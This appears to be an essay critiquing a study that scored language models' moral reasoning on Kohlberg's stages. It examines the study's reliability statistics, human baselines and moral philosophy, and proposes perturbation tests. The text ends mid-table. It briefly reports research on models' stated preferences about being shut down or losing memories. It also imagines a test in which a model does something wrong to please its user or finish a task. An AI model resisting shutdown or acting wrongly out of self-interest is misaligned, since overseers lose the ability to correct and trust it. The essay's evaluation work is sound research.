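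The published breakdown of each model's answers by stage suggests a consistency coefficient far below 0.90. With eighteen whole-stage scores per model, the typical spread within a model is nearly half a stage, and the coefficient for single scores is about 0.2. If each cell is an average over three prompts, and the leftover variation behaves like independent noise, the coefficient is still below 0.5. These are rough estimates from tables that don't fully agree with one another.

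The reported coefficient may be for a model's average over all six dilemmas rather than for single scores. Averaging reduces noise, so a single-score coefficient of 0.6 becomes 0.90 for an average of six. A coefficient that high for the averages would show that six dilemmas are enough to rank the models fairly reliably, but not whether a model scores about the same on each dilemma.

The models' stages may still vary little. The dilemma averages differ by only a third of a stage, and going by the second small table, we should expect a low ICC from models that all score about the same everywhere. But the coefficient adds no support to the claim, and if it were as high as reported, it would count against part of it.

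### Ceilings and coarse scales

An ICC depends heavily on which subjects are in the table. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that it falls when the people tested are more alike, even if measurement error stays the same. They discuss laboratory tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may spell a different colour. The Stroop effect appeared in every attempt in a large replication project. But an effect that almost everybody shows to the same degree does little to distinguish one person from another, so a task can produce its effect very dependably in experiments and still have a poor ICC.

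Ratings of chatbots show the same dependence. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts rated 60 pieces of advice from three sources, and ICC(2,1) was 0.93. It was lower within any one source because the advice varied less, so the experts' individual quirks mattered more. Similarly, adding a very weak model that always scored Stage 2 to the thirteen models would, on the estimates above, raise the coefficient for averaged scores from below 0.5 to above 0.9 with no change in the other models' answers.

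Models that score near the top of a scale are also hard to analyse, because their scores vary so little. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports an ICC(2,1) of −0.12 for one model that both of its AI raters had placed at the ceiling. The researchers explain that there was too little variation between cases for the statistic to detect, so the negative value doesn't mean the raters agreed less than chance would predict.

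Measures of agreement between raters have the same problem. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters judged whether edits to 100 moral cases had changed the intended feature, and they agreed on 98. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.00 because one rater had said yes to every case and the other to nearly every case. Kasat and colleagues suggest comparing their judges with human raters. That comparison will probably have the same problem, since almost all the answers belong to two stages. Including some answers written deliberately at Stages 2 to 4 would help by giving the raters a wider range of stages to distinguish.

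Kasat and colleagues measure flatness more directly with the standard deviation of each model's scores, which they compare with a human baseline of about 0.75 of a stage. But if a model's answers are all at Stage 5 or 6, its standard deviation can't be higher than about 0.5, even if it splits them evenly between the two. Part of the gap between models and people therefore follows from the models' high scores, and isn't independent evidence that the models ignore the dilemma.

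Scoring in whole stages also loses differences that a finer scale might show. Two answers could both receive a 5 even if one weighs rights against consequences considerably better than the other. Nearly identical answers near the border could receive a 5 and a 6. Liljequist and colleagues restrict the ICC to quantities that numbers can meaningfully represent, as opposed to categories. Kohlberg's stages are ordered categories, and nobody has established that the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 5 to 6. Using the second stage that the judges could add to borderline answers would make the scale somewhat finer.

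### Splitting the variation by source

A better analysis would estimate each source of variation separately instead of combining them in a single ratio:

| Source | What it would mean if this source were large |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models score higher than others whatever the dilemma |
| Dilemma | Some dilemmas draw higher-stage reasons from models in general |
| Model and dilemma in combination | Models respond to the dilemmas, but each in its own way |
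| Repeat sampling | The same model gets different scores when asked the same thing again |

Scores are uniform across dilemmas only if the second source (average differences between dilemmas) and the third (each model's particular response to a dilemma) are both small. An ICC(3,1) ignores the second and merges the third with the fourth, which is chance. With one score per cell, the third and fourth can't be separated. The data of Kasat and colleagues include three answers to each prompt, so they could be used to separate the two and to estimate the effect of the prompt.

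Such results should be given in stages as well as percentages of variance, because a percentage doesn't show how large the differences are. If every model scored within a tenth of a stage of 5.5 on every dilemma, the dilemmas could account for 80% of the variance and the models would still be uniform in practice.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this kind of analysis to the preferences that models express about matters such as being shut down or losing their memories. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes using five styles of question, with five repeats of each, and found that a model's ranking of the outcomes usually did not stay the same when the style of question changed. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% was specific to the combination of model, outcome and question style, and only 12.4% came from differences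 that held across styles. He estimated that measuring a model's ranking dependably would require about 38 styles of question.

Hung worked alone in a short research sprint and had to drop three of the eight models from the main analysis because too few of their answers could be scored. His method is still a useful guide. He simulated data in which question style had no effect, and found that the share the calculation produced by chance was below 36.5% in 95% of cases. His result also suggests caution about moral stages, which may likewise depend on whether a judge or a questionnaire is used to measure them.

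The number of models limits how precise this approach can be. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used it to test whether safety benchmarks rank models dependably. Combinations of model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance, and the overall reliability coefficient was 0.25. But with only five models, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, or from useless to good. Thirteen models are better than five, but still few enough that an interval is essential. Separate estimates also help in planning the next study, because they show whether a test needs more repeats or more models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which examines the brands that models recommend, replaced a single ICC with separate estimates for this reason.

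### How much a stage reveals about the dilemma

Mutual information measures more directly whether answers depend on the dilemma. It is the amount, in bits, by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone picks one of the six dilemmas at random, shows it to a model and reports only the stage that the answer received. The mutual information would be zero if the stage had nothing to do with the dilemma, and log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.58, if the stage always identified the dilemma.

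Stage labels carry too little information to reliably identify which dilemma a model was answering, even if the model reasoned perfectly about each one. Their mutual information with any other variable can't exceed their own entropy, which is 1.55 bits for the study's pooled distribution. There is also no reason to want the labels to identify dilemmas, since the scale ranks the form of an argument and is meant to ignore its subject.

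The actual figure appears to be far below the limit. If every label is 5 or 6, the published averages imply that stage and dilemma share only about 0.04 bits of information. Someone who used the stage to guess the most likely dilemma (the trolley problem for Stage 6, the stolen food for Stage 5) would be right about 22% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing at random. This estimate supports the study's basic observation better than its ICC does, because it measures the link between dilemma and score, which is weak.

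Verdicts carry more information about the dilemma than stages do, because verdicts differed sharply between dilemmas. If we count the near-unanimous verdicts as unanimous and the mixed ones as an even split, the mutual information between verdict and dilemma is about 0.58 bits, more than ten times that between stage and dilemma.

In small samples, chance alone makes some labels more common for some dilemmas. For one model with eighteen labels divided between two stages, the expected mutual information would be about 0.2 bits even if the dilemma had no effect. Researchers can allow for this by shuffling the dilemmas among the answers many times and checking whether the real mutual information is unusually high compared with the shuffled values.

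Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, applied mutual information to the reasoning text itself. They were training models to act as agents on tasks such as planning and web navigation, and noticed that a model's reasoning could look varied while following a template that ignored the task. They call this template collapse. Researchers usually watch for trouble with entropy, but the total variety in a model's reasoning is the sum of two parts:

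H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The entropy of the reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of I(X;Z), its mutual information with the input X, and H(Z|X), the variety that remains when the input stays the same. A model that rephrases one stock speech in many ways has a high H(Z|X) and an I(X;Z) near zero. The entropy that Kasat and colleagues report for stage labels has a related limitation. A model's labels can spread over several stages because of the dilemma, the prompt or chance, and the entropy doesn't distinguish between these causes.

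To estimate I(X;Z), Wang and colleagues calculated the probability the model would give each piece of reasoning after each prompt in a batch. They then counted how often the true prompt gave the reasoning its highest probability. With 64 prompts, this would happen about 1.6% of the time for pure template reasoning. Their best measure of this type correlated with final task performance at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

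With six moral dilemmas, guessing which one an answer addresses would be right about 17% of the time. Most models would probably score close to 100%, because an answer that mentions a druggist can only be about the Heinz dilemma. That score would rule out identical outputs, but a stock speech that mentions the druggist would pass as easily as a real argument. The test is informative only after someone removes the names and other identifying details, so that answers have to be matched to dilemmas by their reasons.

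## How consistent people are across dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues find the models' uniformity suspicious partly because they believe people are much less uniform. In a chart caption, they write that human ICCs for moral reasoning "typically fall well below 0.60", compared with more than 0.90 for every model. They give no source for the human figure. They also say that studies consistently find people reasoning at different stages in different dilemmas, but they don't name any of these studies. In the limitations section they refer to "the human ICC studies we cite", though fifteen of the sixteen works in their reference list are about language models.

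The sixteenth is *The Moral Machine Experiment* by Awad and colleagues (2018), an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so nobody could assign Kohlberg stages to its data. Kasat and colleagues describe it as a baseline for moral preferences. But in their appendix they credit it with "developmental distributions", and say they estimated some human reference values from these and from unspecified broader literature on moral development.

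The researchers' own human figures allow a rough check that the paper doesn't include. They put typical human reasoning at about 5% Stage 1, 10% Stage 2, 15% Stage 3, 50% Stage 4, 15% Stage 5 and 5% Stage 6. Treated as shares of answers, these percentages have a variance of about 1.29. If one person's scores have a standard deviation of 0.75, which the researchers use as a human baseline, variation within people contributes about 0.56 to that total and differences between people contribute the other 0.73. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people, which here is about 0.56, just below 0.60.

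The comparable estimate for the models was about 0.2. People would be more consistent than models by this statistic, because they differ from one another much more than the models do.

The human value, like any ICC, also depends on who is in the sample. Without the answers at Stages 1 and 2, the variance in moral stage across the human answers falls to about 0.57. A standard deviation of 0.75 within each person accounts for almost all of this variance, so the ICC drops nearly to zero. A human ICC for moral stage therefore means little unless we know whether the sample included children.

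A low human value could also come from careless raters or people's off days, and not from attention to the details of a dilemma.

### Structured wholeness

Kohlberg's claim of structured wholeness is that a person reasons at one stage, or at two adjacent ones, whatever the dilemma. If a child gave Stage 2 reasons about the Heinz dilemma, Stage 4 reasons about a promise and Stage 1 reasons about a lie, the stages would only be labels for separate opinions. His theory therefore depended on people reasoning consistently across dilemmas.

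Crain illustrates the idea of consistent reasoning with a question from the scoring manual about why people should keep promises. Children at Stage 1 talk about obeying rules, as they do when discussing the Heinz dilemma, and children at Stage 2 talk about favours they may need in return. Crain also reports an estimate, from a long-running study that Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published in 1983, that subjects scored at their dominant stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas. Kohlberg didn't expect perfect consistency, since some people would be moving from one stage to the next.

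The same measure can be calculated for the thirteen models from their published averages and stage breakdown. On average, about 69% of a model's answers are at its most common stage, very close to the figure for Kohlberg's subjects. Individual models range from 50%, for Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.1, to 100%, for two Qwen models. Some of the variation in a model's answers comes from the three prompts rather than the dilemmas, so the models' consistency across dilemmas is, if anything, a little higher.

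The resemblance disappears if we merge Stages 5 and 6, as Kohlberg's later scoring did, because the models' average then rises to about 98%. The scoring units also differ, since Kohlberg's raters matched particular reasons to examples in a manual, whereas the model judge graded whole answers.

Kasat and colleagues interpret consistency in two different ways. They treat uniform stages as evidence against reasoning, but they also argue that each model's answers are too scattered over the six stages to show "genuine developmental consolidation". The second argument is close to Kohlberg's because they treat settling into a stage as a sign of real development.

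The figures behind the second argument also seem to be wrong. Kasat and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 when all six stages are equally common to 0.83 when every answer is at one stage. They report an average of 0.31 for the models and say that human distributions typically exceed 0.60. But the coefficient calculated from their table of human percentages is 0.43, and the one calculated from their pooled percentages for the models is 0.62. A model that uses only Stages 5 and 6 can't score below 0.67. Their own data therefore show that the models are more concentrated than people, which contradicts the claim that the models are too scattered.

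### Everyday dilemmas

Psychologists have also disputed structured wholeness. Researchers pooled several sets of stage data and analysed them with a Rasch model, which places people and test items on a common scale. They found support for stages as distinct ways of reasoning that hold together as wholes, and evidence of an additional stage between 3 and 4. But starting in 1991, Dennis Krebs and colleagues reported that people used lower-stage reasoning on everyday dilemmas than on Kohlberg's.

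If they are right, Kohlberg's dilemmas may exaggerate how consistent people are. A person discussing Heinz has nothing to gain from either answer and may offer the best argument they know. Someone deciding whether to drive home after a few drinks has a stake in the answer and may settle for a worse argument. Nisan and Koriat's pupils showed a smaller shift even on standard dilemmas, arguing at a slightly lower stage when they had to defend an action they had rejected.

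In 2005, Krebs and Kathy Denton proposed replacing Kohlberg's approach with a pragmatic one, closer to everyday social behaviour and to how people cooperate in society. Gibbs (2006), who had worked with Kohlberg on the 1983 study, replied that they raised some legitimate questions but that their proposal was "at best premature". He noted that many researchers in Kohlberg's tradition already considered the original model inadequate, and pointed to revisions such as James Rest's, which reinterprets the stages as schemas. In Rest's view, a person has several schemas available at once and relies on some more than others, so a mixture of stages is normal.

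This dispute is relevant to the models because Kasat and colleagues say that people shift between stages depending on the stakes, how familiar the situation is and their cultural context. Krebs's findings would support this, but Krebs compared Kohlberg's dilemmas with everyday ones, while all six dilemmas in the model study are classic hypothetical cases. To find out whether models lack the shift that Krebs found in people, researchers would have to give them everyday dilemmas as well.

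They would also have to decide what counts as an everyday dilemma for a chatbot. A question about whether someone else should drive after drinking is still hypothetical for the model, which never has to make that choice. A closer parallel might be a task in which the model can please its user or finish its work by doing something wrong. If it gave worse reasons there, it would resemble Krebs's subjects, but that would hardly count in its favour, because variation across dilemmas can come from self-interest or excuse-making as well as from careful attention to the case.

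### The human stage baseline

Kasat and colleagues call their human percentages an adult baseline in one chart and developmental norms elsewhere, but these differ because people's stages change with age. A textbook graph, *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, plots the data that Colby and colleagues published in 1983. Reasoning at Stages 1 and 2 fell sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rose and then declined, and Stage 4 increased steadily into young adulthood. Stage 5 reasoning also became more common with age but remained rare.

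Those data support the general picture that adults reason mostly at the conventional level, and models that answer almost entirely at Stages 5 and 6 do look unusual by comparison. But the detailed baseline matches the data less well. It places 15% of human reasoning at Stages 1 and 2, which is a lot for adults if such reasoning drops away in early adolescence, and 5% at Stage 6, which Kohlberg had dropped. The graph is also a limited baseline for people in general, since its subjects were all male and came from relatively well-off backgrounds.

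Even a better baseline wouldn't show how consistent people are, because it describes a population rather than its individual members. The human percentages that Kasat and colleagues use could come from a hundred perfectly consistent people who each reason at one stage on every dilemma, with five at Stage 1, ten at Stage 2 and so on. They could also come from a hundred very inconsistent people who each move among all six stages in those same proportions.

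Kasat and colleagues also use the baseline to argue that if models really developed moral reasoning, their stages would rise with size and converge on the Stage 4 pattern of most adults. In their data, size explained only about 5% of the variance in stage scores, and even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. But a small model isn't a younger version of a large one, since both have finished training on text written mostly by adults. A good moral reasoner also needn't end up at the human average. Kohlberg considered Stage 5 reasoning more adequate than Stage 4, so on his theory a system that surpassed most adults would be unusual but not defective.

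### What a fair comparison needs

A fair study would give people and models the same dilemmas in the same words, and the same raters would score both without knowing which answers came from people. It would ask follow-up questions, like those in Kohlberg's interviews, of everyone or no one. It would also ask for answers of similar length, because the models tuned for reasoning wrote 387 words on average, and a rater has far less chance of finding a Stage 5 argument in a person's two-sentence answer.

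Researchers should compare one person with one model. For each, they could calculate how many stages the answers move, on average, between dilemmas, and what share of answers are at the most common stage. Repeating some dilemmas would show how much a score changes by chance. This is harder with people because they remember their earlier answers, whereas a model can start each conversation afresh. Researchers could instead give people reworded versions some weeks apart, and give the models the same versions.

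Most adults score near the middle of Kohlberg's scale and can move in either direction, but a model that averages 5.4 has almost no room to move up. The most informative comparison group would therefore be people who also average above Stage 5, perhaps including some moral philosophers, since one of the prompts asked the models to respond as one. If those people moved between stages much more than the models did, the models' uniformity would be unusual even at that level. High scores alone could explain the uniformity if those people moved as little as the models.

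## Whether giving the same kind of reason means ignoring the case

Suppose a fair comparison showed that models really do move between stages less than equally high-scoring people. Kasat and colleagues would still need an argument to get from there to the conclusion that the models aren't reasoning about the dilemmas. Their argument runs like this:

1. The six dilemmas are different moral problems.
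2. A model gives the same output for all six.
3. A system that gives the same output for different inputs is not reasoning about those inputs.
4. So the model is not reasoning about the dilemmas.

They add that the output is "a function of training, not of the problem".

They state this conclusion more cautiously in some places than in others, and the cautious version is easier to defend. In their methods section, they say that behavioural tests alone can't settle whether models have genuine moral reasoning. In their discussion, they call the absence of such reasoning an interpretive hypothesis that would need evidence from inside the models. But a few paragraphs later, they write that models with identical stages for harm, property and loyalty are "contradicting the premise that they are reasoning at all".

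### Where the argument can fail

The study found low mutual information between the dilemma and the stage that a judge assigns to the model's answer, meaning that the stage hardly changes from one dilemma to another. Step 2 needs the answer itself to stay the same, and that doesn't follow, because the judge sorts countless different texts into only six stages. Identical answers should get the same stage, but two answers with the same stage may have almost nothing in common.

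A housing court judge might cite the same statute in every eviction case and still decide each case on its facts. One tenant keeps her flat because the landlord gave notice six days short, and another loses his because the landlord has proved months of unpaid rent. The statute itself makes the outcome depend on the notice and the rent. A clerk who files judgments under "statute", "precedent" or "discretion" would put both in the statute folder. But the clerk would also use that folder for a judge who cites the statute and grants every eviction regardless of the facts. The only way to tell the two judges apart is to read their judgments alongside the facts of each case.

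Kasat and colleagues come close to making this point when they remark, about an earlier benchmark, that models may invoke different principles while all using the same post-conventional register. If so, one model can presumably invoke different principles in two dilemmas while using the same register, and a score for the register won't show the difference.

Step 3 is also too strong. Identical outputs are a bad sign only when the inputs differ in something that ought to change the output. A smoke alarm that stays silent in six rooms is working correctly if none of them contains smoke. Kohlberg's stages rank only the form of an argument, so a change of subject is a reason for a model's verdict to change, but not its stage. The models' verdicts did change between dilemmas.

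Training and the dilemma can both explain a model's output, just as a calculator's answer depends on how engineers built it and which keys someone presses. Training determines how a model responds to dilemmas, but it can produce a model whose response depends on the details of each one.

### Answers that fill in a form

The argument is much stronger if the answers share their substance as well as their stage. Imagine that every answer followed this invented pattern:

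> This dilemma sets [one value] against [another]. Both deserve respect, and reasonable people disagree. We must weigh the consequences for everyone affected while honouring their dignity. On balance, [this person] should [do this].

The model would fill in "property" and "life" for Heinz, and "honesty" and "kindness" for the doctor. The outputs wouldn't be identical, so the argument as Kasat and colleagues state it wouldn't apply. Their suspicion would still be right, because only the words in the brackets would depend on the case.

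Besides removing identifying details from answers and matching them to dilemmas, researchers could detect such a form by reversing an answer's verdict and leaving the rest unchanged. In the pattern above, "Heinz should steal the drug" and "Heinz should not steal the drug" fit equally well, since nothing before the last sentence favours either. But an answer that says Heinz should take the drug because nobody can undo a death would stop making sense if its verdict were reversed. Researchers could also check whether an answer uses facts peculiar to the dilemma to support its reasoning, rather than merely mentioning them. For example, an answer might use the druggist's refusal to let Heinz pay later to support the claim that Heinz had run out of lawful options.

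Even if a model's justifications were boilerplate, its verdicts could still depend on the facts of each case. A bank might work out each loan decision from the applicant's income and debts, then send everyone it rejects the same paragraph about affordability, which would be useless as an explanation. A model might likewise base its verdict on the details of a dilemma and then attach a stock justification. That would be a fault in its explanations. Finding out whether it happens requires evidence about what produced the verdict.

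### What moral philosophers expect of a good reasoner

Philosophers disagree about how much a good reasoner's justifications should vary from case to case. The Oxford philosopher Richard Hare held that moral judgments are universalizable. If you say that someone ought to do something, you must say the same of anyone in a situation with the same relevant features, and who the people are is never relevant in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives one of his examples. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B simply decides to imprison A, there may be no argument to offer him. But if B says that he ought to imprison A, he accepts a principle that would let C imprison him, and he is unlikely to want that.

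A model would violate universalizability if it told Heinz to steal the drug but told a woman with a dying husband, in otherwise the same position, not to. Giving unrelated reasons for Heinz and the broken promise wouldn't violate it. But anyone who defends Heinz on the grounds that life outweighs property must also defend the food thief if the family is starving, or point to a relevant difference.

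Hare also distinguished universal principles from general ones. A universal principle refers to no particular individuals, whereas a general principle covers a wide range of acts. "Always give true evidence" is just as universal as "Always tell the truth", but it is less general. A reasoner could therefore meet Hare's requirement of universality with six narrow principles, one for each dilemma, or with a single broad one.

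Hare came to favour a very broad principle. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that anyone who makes moral judgments must give equal weight to the preferences of everybody affected, which led him to a form of utilitarianism. A strict follower of this theory could give the same reason in all six dilemmas, that the action best satisfies everyone's preferences. But to reach a verdict in each case, she would need to know facts such as how many people are on each track, what the friend stands to lose, and whether the patient wants to hear the diagnosis.

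In practice, a utilitarian might talk about promises in one dilemma and honesty in another because these are good guides to decisions, even if a single principle explains all her verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that guide people's decisions, and compares them to advice about shares. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. Varied justifications can therefore come from a single principle, and uniform ones don't prove that the facts are making no difference.

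Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, described his conclusions as the "mirror image" of Hare's. Particularists doubt that moral thought needs principles. Their best-known argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. For example, the humour of a remark is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it, and in some settings may be a reason to keep quiet. Dancy thought Hare held that a reason must always count in the same direction, but other philosophers dispute that reading.

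Agreement could work this way in the six dilemmas. In the promise case, the main reason for doing a thing is that someone agreed to do it. In the lifeboat, the passengers' agreement to draw lots might make it fair to act on the result. But if Heinz had agreed to pay $2,000 only because his wife would otherwise die, a particularist could say that his agreement gives him no reason to pay. A critic might reply that the reason in the other two cases was free agreement, which Heinz never gave. Several philosophers defend this kind of reply, which makes the context part of the reason, but Dancy rejects it.

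Other critics accept holism but deny that it leads to particularism, because rules may govern how reasons change with context. On one reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the act is consistent with the moral law.

We should expect a particularist's justifications to vary more than a strict utilitarian's, but some may still repeat. Under holism, any reason could count differently in some possible case, but a few reasons may in fact count the same way every time. A particularist could therefore cite saving life in the Heinz, trolley and lifeboat dilemmas without contradicting herself.

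In 1930, W. D. Ross took a position between the two. He thought that certain duties, such as gratitude, always carry some weight, but he saw little use in exceptionless rules about what to do overall. A follower of Ross would consider the same short list of duties in every dilemma and might find a different one decisive each time. A judge who recorded only which duties she mentioned would see her reasoning as uniform, and would need to record which duty was decisive to see how it varied.

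Kohlberg's scale favors one of these views by reserving its highest stage for universal principles. A judge model that follows the definitions might therefore mark down a thoughtful particularist. It might also reward an answer that states a principle without applying it to the case.

Both sides agree that if an act is wrong, some other feature of it makes it wrong. A justification ought to name that feature, and the form about weighing values and honouring dignity doesn't. But a poor justification doesn't prove that the judgment was poor. Some particularists compare moral judgment to perception, and the Stanford entry notes that people can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar follows rules. Someone who perceives what matters in each moral case might judge it well and still explain her judgments in the same few phrases.

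### Moral language without moral competence

Conversely, a model might name exactly the right features of a dilemma because it has absorbed what people have written about that dilemma. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, raised this worry in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, reports that they distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data.

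Haas and colleagues propose questions that models can't have seen before, written so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. The six dilemmas, by contrast, are famous. Haas and colleagues also want each question asked in several wordings and formats. They cite research in which some models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief answer in the model's own words.

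*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports another of their concerns, that models can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may have no stable one. This and the complaint about uniformity could both be true, because a model might have one default way of talking about dilemmas and adopt others on request. Kasat and colleagues couldn't have seen much of this switching, because they asked models to play only one role, a moral philosopher.

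Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. But the group mainly argues that existing tests can't establish competence. If the tests are that weak, a model's failure on them may also be hard to interpret.

Snoswell and colleagues criticise existing tests for a different reason. They define moral sensitivity as the ability to work out which facts of a situation matter morally, and they say researchers nearly always do this work for the model. By their count, only one of the 69 papers they surveyed gave models raw information and had them pick out the relevant facts. Nearly every sentence of the Heinz story matters morally, so a model can seem attentive by repeating the story back. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to use unedited records of what AI agents saw and did, without cutting them down to the moment of decision,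 and to check whether a model notices that anything moral is at stake.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored models on whether they identified the relevant features, weighted them, connected them to moral reasons, reached a coherent judgment and recognised when they needed more information. MINT Lab reports that the models generally did better than non-experts on standard stories. When new stories buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the reversal suggests that tidy dilemmas like the six can make a model look more sensitive than it is.

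### Changing one fact at a time

Haas and colleagues also recommend changing both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details of a question. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its judgment when the party is added, but not when the day is changed.

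The same can be done with the doctor's dilemma. Suppose a model says that the doctor should tell the patient her diagnosis. Researchers could then change one fact and ask again, with four possible results:

| | The answer moves | The answer stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant change:** the patient has asked not to hear bad news | Counts for problem-sensitivity if the new fact explains the move | Counts against it if neither the verdict nor the reasons take account of her request |
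| **Irrelevant change:** the appointment is on Tuesday instead of Monday | Counts against it | Counts for it, but only if the model also responds to relevant changes |

The answer here includes both the verdict and the reasons for it. If the patient's disease is contagious, a model could sensibly recommend telling her despite her request, but it should explain why the danger to others outweighs her wishes. That explanation would count as a change in the answer even though the verdict is the same.

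Neither row is enough by itself. A model that always recommended telling the truth would pass every test with an irrelevant change. A model that chose between two verdicts by tossing a coin would change its verdict after about half of the relevant changes. A simple way to catch both is to subtract one rate from the other:

D = P(answer moves | relevant change) − P(answer moves | irrelevant change)

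D is 0 both for a model that never changes its answer and for one that answers by coin toss (0.5 − 0.5). It would be 1 for a model that responded to every relevant change and no irrelevant one. Researchers would also have to repeat the unchanged question, since some models give different answers to the same question.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model keeps identifying the same moral features when irrelevant details change. The researchers chose this test because using a language model to judge moral sensitivity assumes that the judge already has that ability. The test avoids having to decide whether each answer is right, but on its own it would also pass a model that listed the same features for every story. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very slight changes to the labels of the options, which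 shouldn't matter, could alter models' apparent moral preferences.

Deciding which changes are relevant takes moral judgment, and particularists warn that a detail can be irrelevant in one case but matter in another. The day of the week makes no difference to whether the doctor should tell the truth, but it could decide the promise case if the woman promised to help her friend move on Saturday. Researchers therefore can't use one list of irrelevant details for every dilemma. They need to decide what matters in each story before they see the models' answers, or they may be tempted to call a change irrelevant because a model ignored it.

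Comparing the six original dilemmas is a poor substitute for this test, because almost every fact changes between the trolley dilemma and the doctor dilemma. If the verdict changes too, nobody can tell which fact changed it, or whether the model reproduced the popular answer to each story from its training data.

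## Comparing the wording and structure of answers

Kasat and colleagues call the models' answers "logically indistinguishable" across the six dilemmas, but they base this on the stage scores. When they analysed the wording, they compared models with one another, not dilemmas. They used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is common in one text and rare in the rest, and then plotted each model as a single point on a map with two axes. Models with similar training sat close together, but the map can't show whether a model wrote differently about the Heinz dilemma than about the trolley problem.

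Other researchers have compared answers case by case. Their methods can show how much of a model's text stays the same when the case changes, and whether the model repeats its phrasing, the order of its steps or its reasons.

### Measuring how alike two texts are

The simplest way to compare two answers is to count the words they share, but this misses paraphrases. "Nobody can undo her death" and "dying is irreversible" have no words in common. Researchers therefore often use sentence embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, after training that places texts with similar meanings close together. To compare two texts, researchers treat their embeddings as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

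cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for talk of obligations and one for talk of survival. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, and few of those numbers have a clear meaning. If the answer about Heinz is (3, 4) and the one about the food thief is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the answer about the broken promise is (5, 0), its similarity to the Heinz answer is 15 / 25 = 0.60. An answer at (6, 8) would get the same scores as the one at (3, 4), because similarity depends only on the embedding's direction.

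Embeddings tend to capture a text's topic better than its position. Two answers that disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug would usually get a high similarity score, since they discuss the same things in much the same words.

### A thousand cases with noise added

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* presents MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral stories. Several of the researchers had earlier worked on *Discerning What Matters*, in which irrelevant facts misled some models. They reached a more favourable conclusion in the new paper.

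The researchers built the set around five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and four social settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 stories, and they selected 1,000 that covered the combinations evenly. In one story, the Patel family gathers every New Year to read a letter from the eldest relative and share out the care of ageing family members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, because the ritual tends to push the same women into unpaid work. Her father says the tradition holds the family together.

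The researchers then made noisy versions of the stories by adding one of three kinds of irrelevant material. The first was a short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story, unrelated to the original and placed before it. The second was a set of details that GPT-5.4 added within the original story, such as the Patels hearing a clock tick and chairs creak. The third was an unrelated chat between a user and a chatbot, placed before the original story. Two experts checked 30 of the stories with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter morally.

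Eight models from early 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each story, three times for each version. The researchers pooled the three lists, removed duplicates and compared the list for the original story with the list for the noisy one. They matched each feature to its closest counterpart in the other list and averaged the results:

S(A → B) = the average, over every feature a in list A, of the highest cos(a, b) for any feature b in list B

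The direction of comparison can affect the score when one list has extra items. Suppose a model lists two features for the original Patel story, the burden on women and the value of tradition. For the noisy version, it lists both in slightly different words and adds the fear of being grabbed by a stranger, taken from an unpleasant story about a drunk man at a railway station. If the original features match their counterparts at 0.9 and 0.8, the score from the original list to the noisy one is 0.85, and the extra item has no effect. In the other direction, the extra item is included in the average, and if its closest match is 0.4, the score drops to 0.70. The researchers calculated both directions, and for every model and type of noise the two averages were within 0.02 of each other.

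To find out what counts as a low score, they made 500 random pairs of stories with different concerns and settings, and measured how similar each model's answers were within each pair. Each model's average is its similarity floor.

| Model | Unrelated cases (floor) | Same case with noise added | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
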